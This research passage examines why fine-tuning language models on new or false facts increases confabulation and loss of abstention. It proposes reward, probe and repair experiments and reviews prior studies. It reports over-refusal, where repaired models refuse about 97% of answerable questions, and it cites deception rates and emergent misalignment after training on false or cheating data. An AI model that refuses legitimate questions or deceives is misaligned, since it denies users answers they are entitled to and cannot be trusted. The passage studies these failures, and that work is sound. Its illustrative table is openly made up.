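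Raising the credit from 0.25 to 0.75 should make the model decline its more doubtful answers. Each credit value gives one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, and plotting these pairs gives a curve. The made-up figures below show how the curve would change. Each cell gives the hit rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Credit for declining | Before fine-tuning | Lower threshold | Worse check | Reward ignored |
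|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 93%, 50% | 98%, 69% | 69%, 50% | 93%, 50% |
| 0.50 | 84%, 31% | 93%, 50% | 60%, 40% | 93%, 50% |
| 0.75 | 69%, 16% | 84%, 31% | 50%, 31% | 93%, 50% |

If the model has a lower threshold, it stays on its old curve but needs a larger credit to reach the same point. If its check is worse, it can't reach the old curve at any credit. If it ignores the reward, its answers don't change. A model could also ignore the reward because fine-tuning has made it bad at following instructions, so the experiment should include an unrelated instruction, such as to answer in capital letters.

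The questions must be hard enough that declining can score better than answering. In one of Cacioli's tasks, a right answer earned full credit, a right answer after a hint earned half, and declining earned a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.6% of the questions directly, and Cacioli takes this as a sign that it doesn't adjust its strategy to difficulty. But its average score was 0.91, so it was right about nine times out of ten, and at that accuracy answering nearly everything is a good strategy.

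### Probes and a brief repair

Probes would add evidence from inside the model. Before fine-tuning, researchers should train them to predict whether an answer will be right, and compare them with a classifier that sees only the question. The probes should read the hidden states both at the name in the question and just before the answer, because a change at the later point may reflect only the decision to answer.

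Each fine-tuned copy would then go through one of three short repairs. The first uses familiar facts and contains no examples of declining. If the model also recovers old facts that weren't in the repair data, the original fine-tuning hadn't erased them. The second pairs "I don't know" with questions that the model can't answer. The third uses the same number of "I don't know" answers but assigns them to questions at random, to show how much of the recovery comes from practice at declining alone.

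Repairs can look successful when they have only made the model refuse. In the honesty study by Shi and colleagues, the figures for a method called rehearsal imply that the repaired model refused about 99% of the false-premise questions and 97% of the answerable ones. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test in which models answer questions using retrieved documents, found a milder version of the problem. A seven-billion-parameter model correctly declined 57% of unanswerable questions before it was trained to abstain and 90% afterwards, but it then attempted only 43% of the answerable ones. It attempted so few partly because the training had taught it to rely only on the documents, while the test also accepted answers from its own knowledge.

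A repair should therefore count as evidence of a surviving check only if the model declines more questions whose answers it doesn't know, without declining many more whose answers it does know.

### What each view predicts

The table shows what each view predicts if it is the whole explanation. "Old facts" are facts that the model knew before fine-tuning and that didn't appear in the training set.

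| Test | Damaged knowledge | Habit of answering | Failed check | Changed character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful training sets | All except familiar truths | Unknown truths, sources by unknown authors | Unknown truths, sources by unknown authors | Known falsehoods, false sources by famous authors |
| Old facts, answer required | Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged | Worse |
| Old facts, multiple choice | Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
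| Things that don't exist | No more inventions | More inventions | More inventions | More inventions |
| Essays and code | Errors only about lost facts | More inventions if the habit crosses formats | More inventions where the model used to check | More inventions |
| Reward for declining | Same curve for facts it never knew | Same curve, lower threshold | Lower curve, or no response | No firm prediction |
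| Probe for correct answers | Works as before | Works as before | Fails if the check is broken, works if the model ignores it | Works, but trait directions shift |
| Repair with "I don't know" | Lost facts don't return | Threshold rises | Good judgement returns quickly if the check survived | Depends on whether honesty in one area spreads |

The first view would be incomplete if, after fine-tuning, a model made up more answers about non-existent things but recalled its old facts as accurately as before. It would still be the best explanation for the model's failures on any old facts that it could neither produce when given ten paraphrases of the question nor pick out in multiple choice.

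A lower curve would count against the second view, because changing the threshold moves a model along its curve without lowering the curve. The comparison with familiar truths tests a narrower claim by Kang and colleagues, that a model's guesses about unfamiliar questions copy the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training set. If training on familiar truths reduced abstentions as much as training on unknown truths, that account would be wrong, and practice at answering any kind of question would be enough to create the habit.

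In one version of the third view, the check survives but the model doesn't use it, and in the other, the check is broken. The first version would be right if the curve fell, the probe still beat the question-only classifier by its old margin, and a few dozen steps of repair training restored good judgement. The second would probably be right if the curve fell, the probe failed, and the repair training produced only indiscriminate refusals. If the curve stayed where it was, both versions would be wrong, whatever the probe showed.

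The fourth view would be weakened if fine-tuning on known falsehoods made a model give harmful or dishonest answers, but did not make it invent a stranger's birthday or explain the Battle for Wagner more often than fine-tuning on familiar truths did. This result would not count against emergent misalignment itself, but the change of character would then explain lying about known facts and not confabulation.

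More than one view can be true, and the most likely result is a mixture, but researchers could still sort the new errors one by one. If the model can't recognize a fact it used to know, the fact is probably lost. If it recognizes the fact but doesn't state it, the fact is either misstated or hard to recall, and paraphrases would help decide which. If the model now answers a question it used to decline, about something it never knew, the error points to the threshold or the check, and the reward curve would separate those two.

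### Results that already exist

Gekhman and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues, and Dang and colleagues all found that learning unknown truths makes models worse at recalling old facts, so this effect is well established. Dang and colleagues also have some evidence about changes of format. When they trained models on multi-step reasoning about unknown people, accuracy fell more on short factual questions than on other kinds of reasoning, probably because the short questions shared more wording with the training examples.

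Much less is known about how training on unknown truths affects abstention. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three sets of new facts, two of them fictional and one from recent news. They first confirmed that both models could decline questions about unfamiliar matters. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters, they asked the models a separate set of questions that the models had no way of answering. Human judges gave both models a score of zero for admitting ignorance, whichever set they had trained on. One question was whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025. The original Llama replied that it wasn't aware of any such announcement. One fine-tuned version answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy", and another named Ringo Starr. The right answer is Pope Francis, who died after the model's training data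 ended.

The first view can't explain this result, because the model had never learned the answer, but the other three could. Shen and colleagues favour something close to a broken check. In the original Llama, the hidden states for familiar facts and for unfamiliar fictional ones formed separate groups. After fine-tuning on one set of fictional facts, the model's hidden states for a different fictional set, which it had not been trained on, became indistinguishable from those for familiar facts.

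This result may not contradict that of Shi and colleagues, whose probes still worked after fine-tuning, because the two studies measured different things. Shi and colleagues tested false premises, which a model can detect by reading the question, while Shen and colleagues tested gaps in the model's own knowledge. Shen and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to confabulation, but their method was weaker. They plotted hidden states at the last token along a few main directions, and a probe might still find a difference that such a plot hides. The change at the last token may also reflect only a change in whether the model will answer.

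The paper's main comparison doesn't include a model trained on familiar truths, so the loss of abstention could come from intensive training on short answers, regardless of their content. But the paper does show that a model can learn new facts without losing abstention. Its method freezes most of the parameters and penalizes the model for changing its response when a made-up name replaces the name in a training question. Models trained this way learned the new facts almost perfectly and still abstained in 95 to 100% of cases where they lacked the answer.

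Studies of training on known falsehoods have tested the effects on a model's existing knowledge and character more thoroughly than the effects on fabrication. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that models still preferred the true answers in multiple choice after learning to state false ones, and that matched training on true answers didn't raise misalignment. Hu and colleagues found a deception rate of 34.5% after training on severely wrong medical answers, compared with 22.2% after training on normal ones. Neither result shows whether the models became more likely to invent answers about things they had never known. The closest evidence is still that GPT-4o made up more facts about recent events after being trained on cheating code.

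Several studies use familiar truths as a control, but Kaplan and colleagues used them to measure how well old facts survived, and Becker and colleagues used them to measure refusals. Nobody has yet run all the tests on the same model after each kind of training, and none of these studies trained a model on invented sources.
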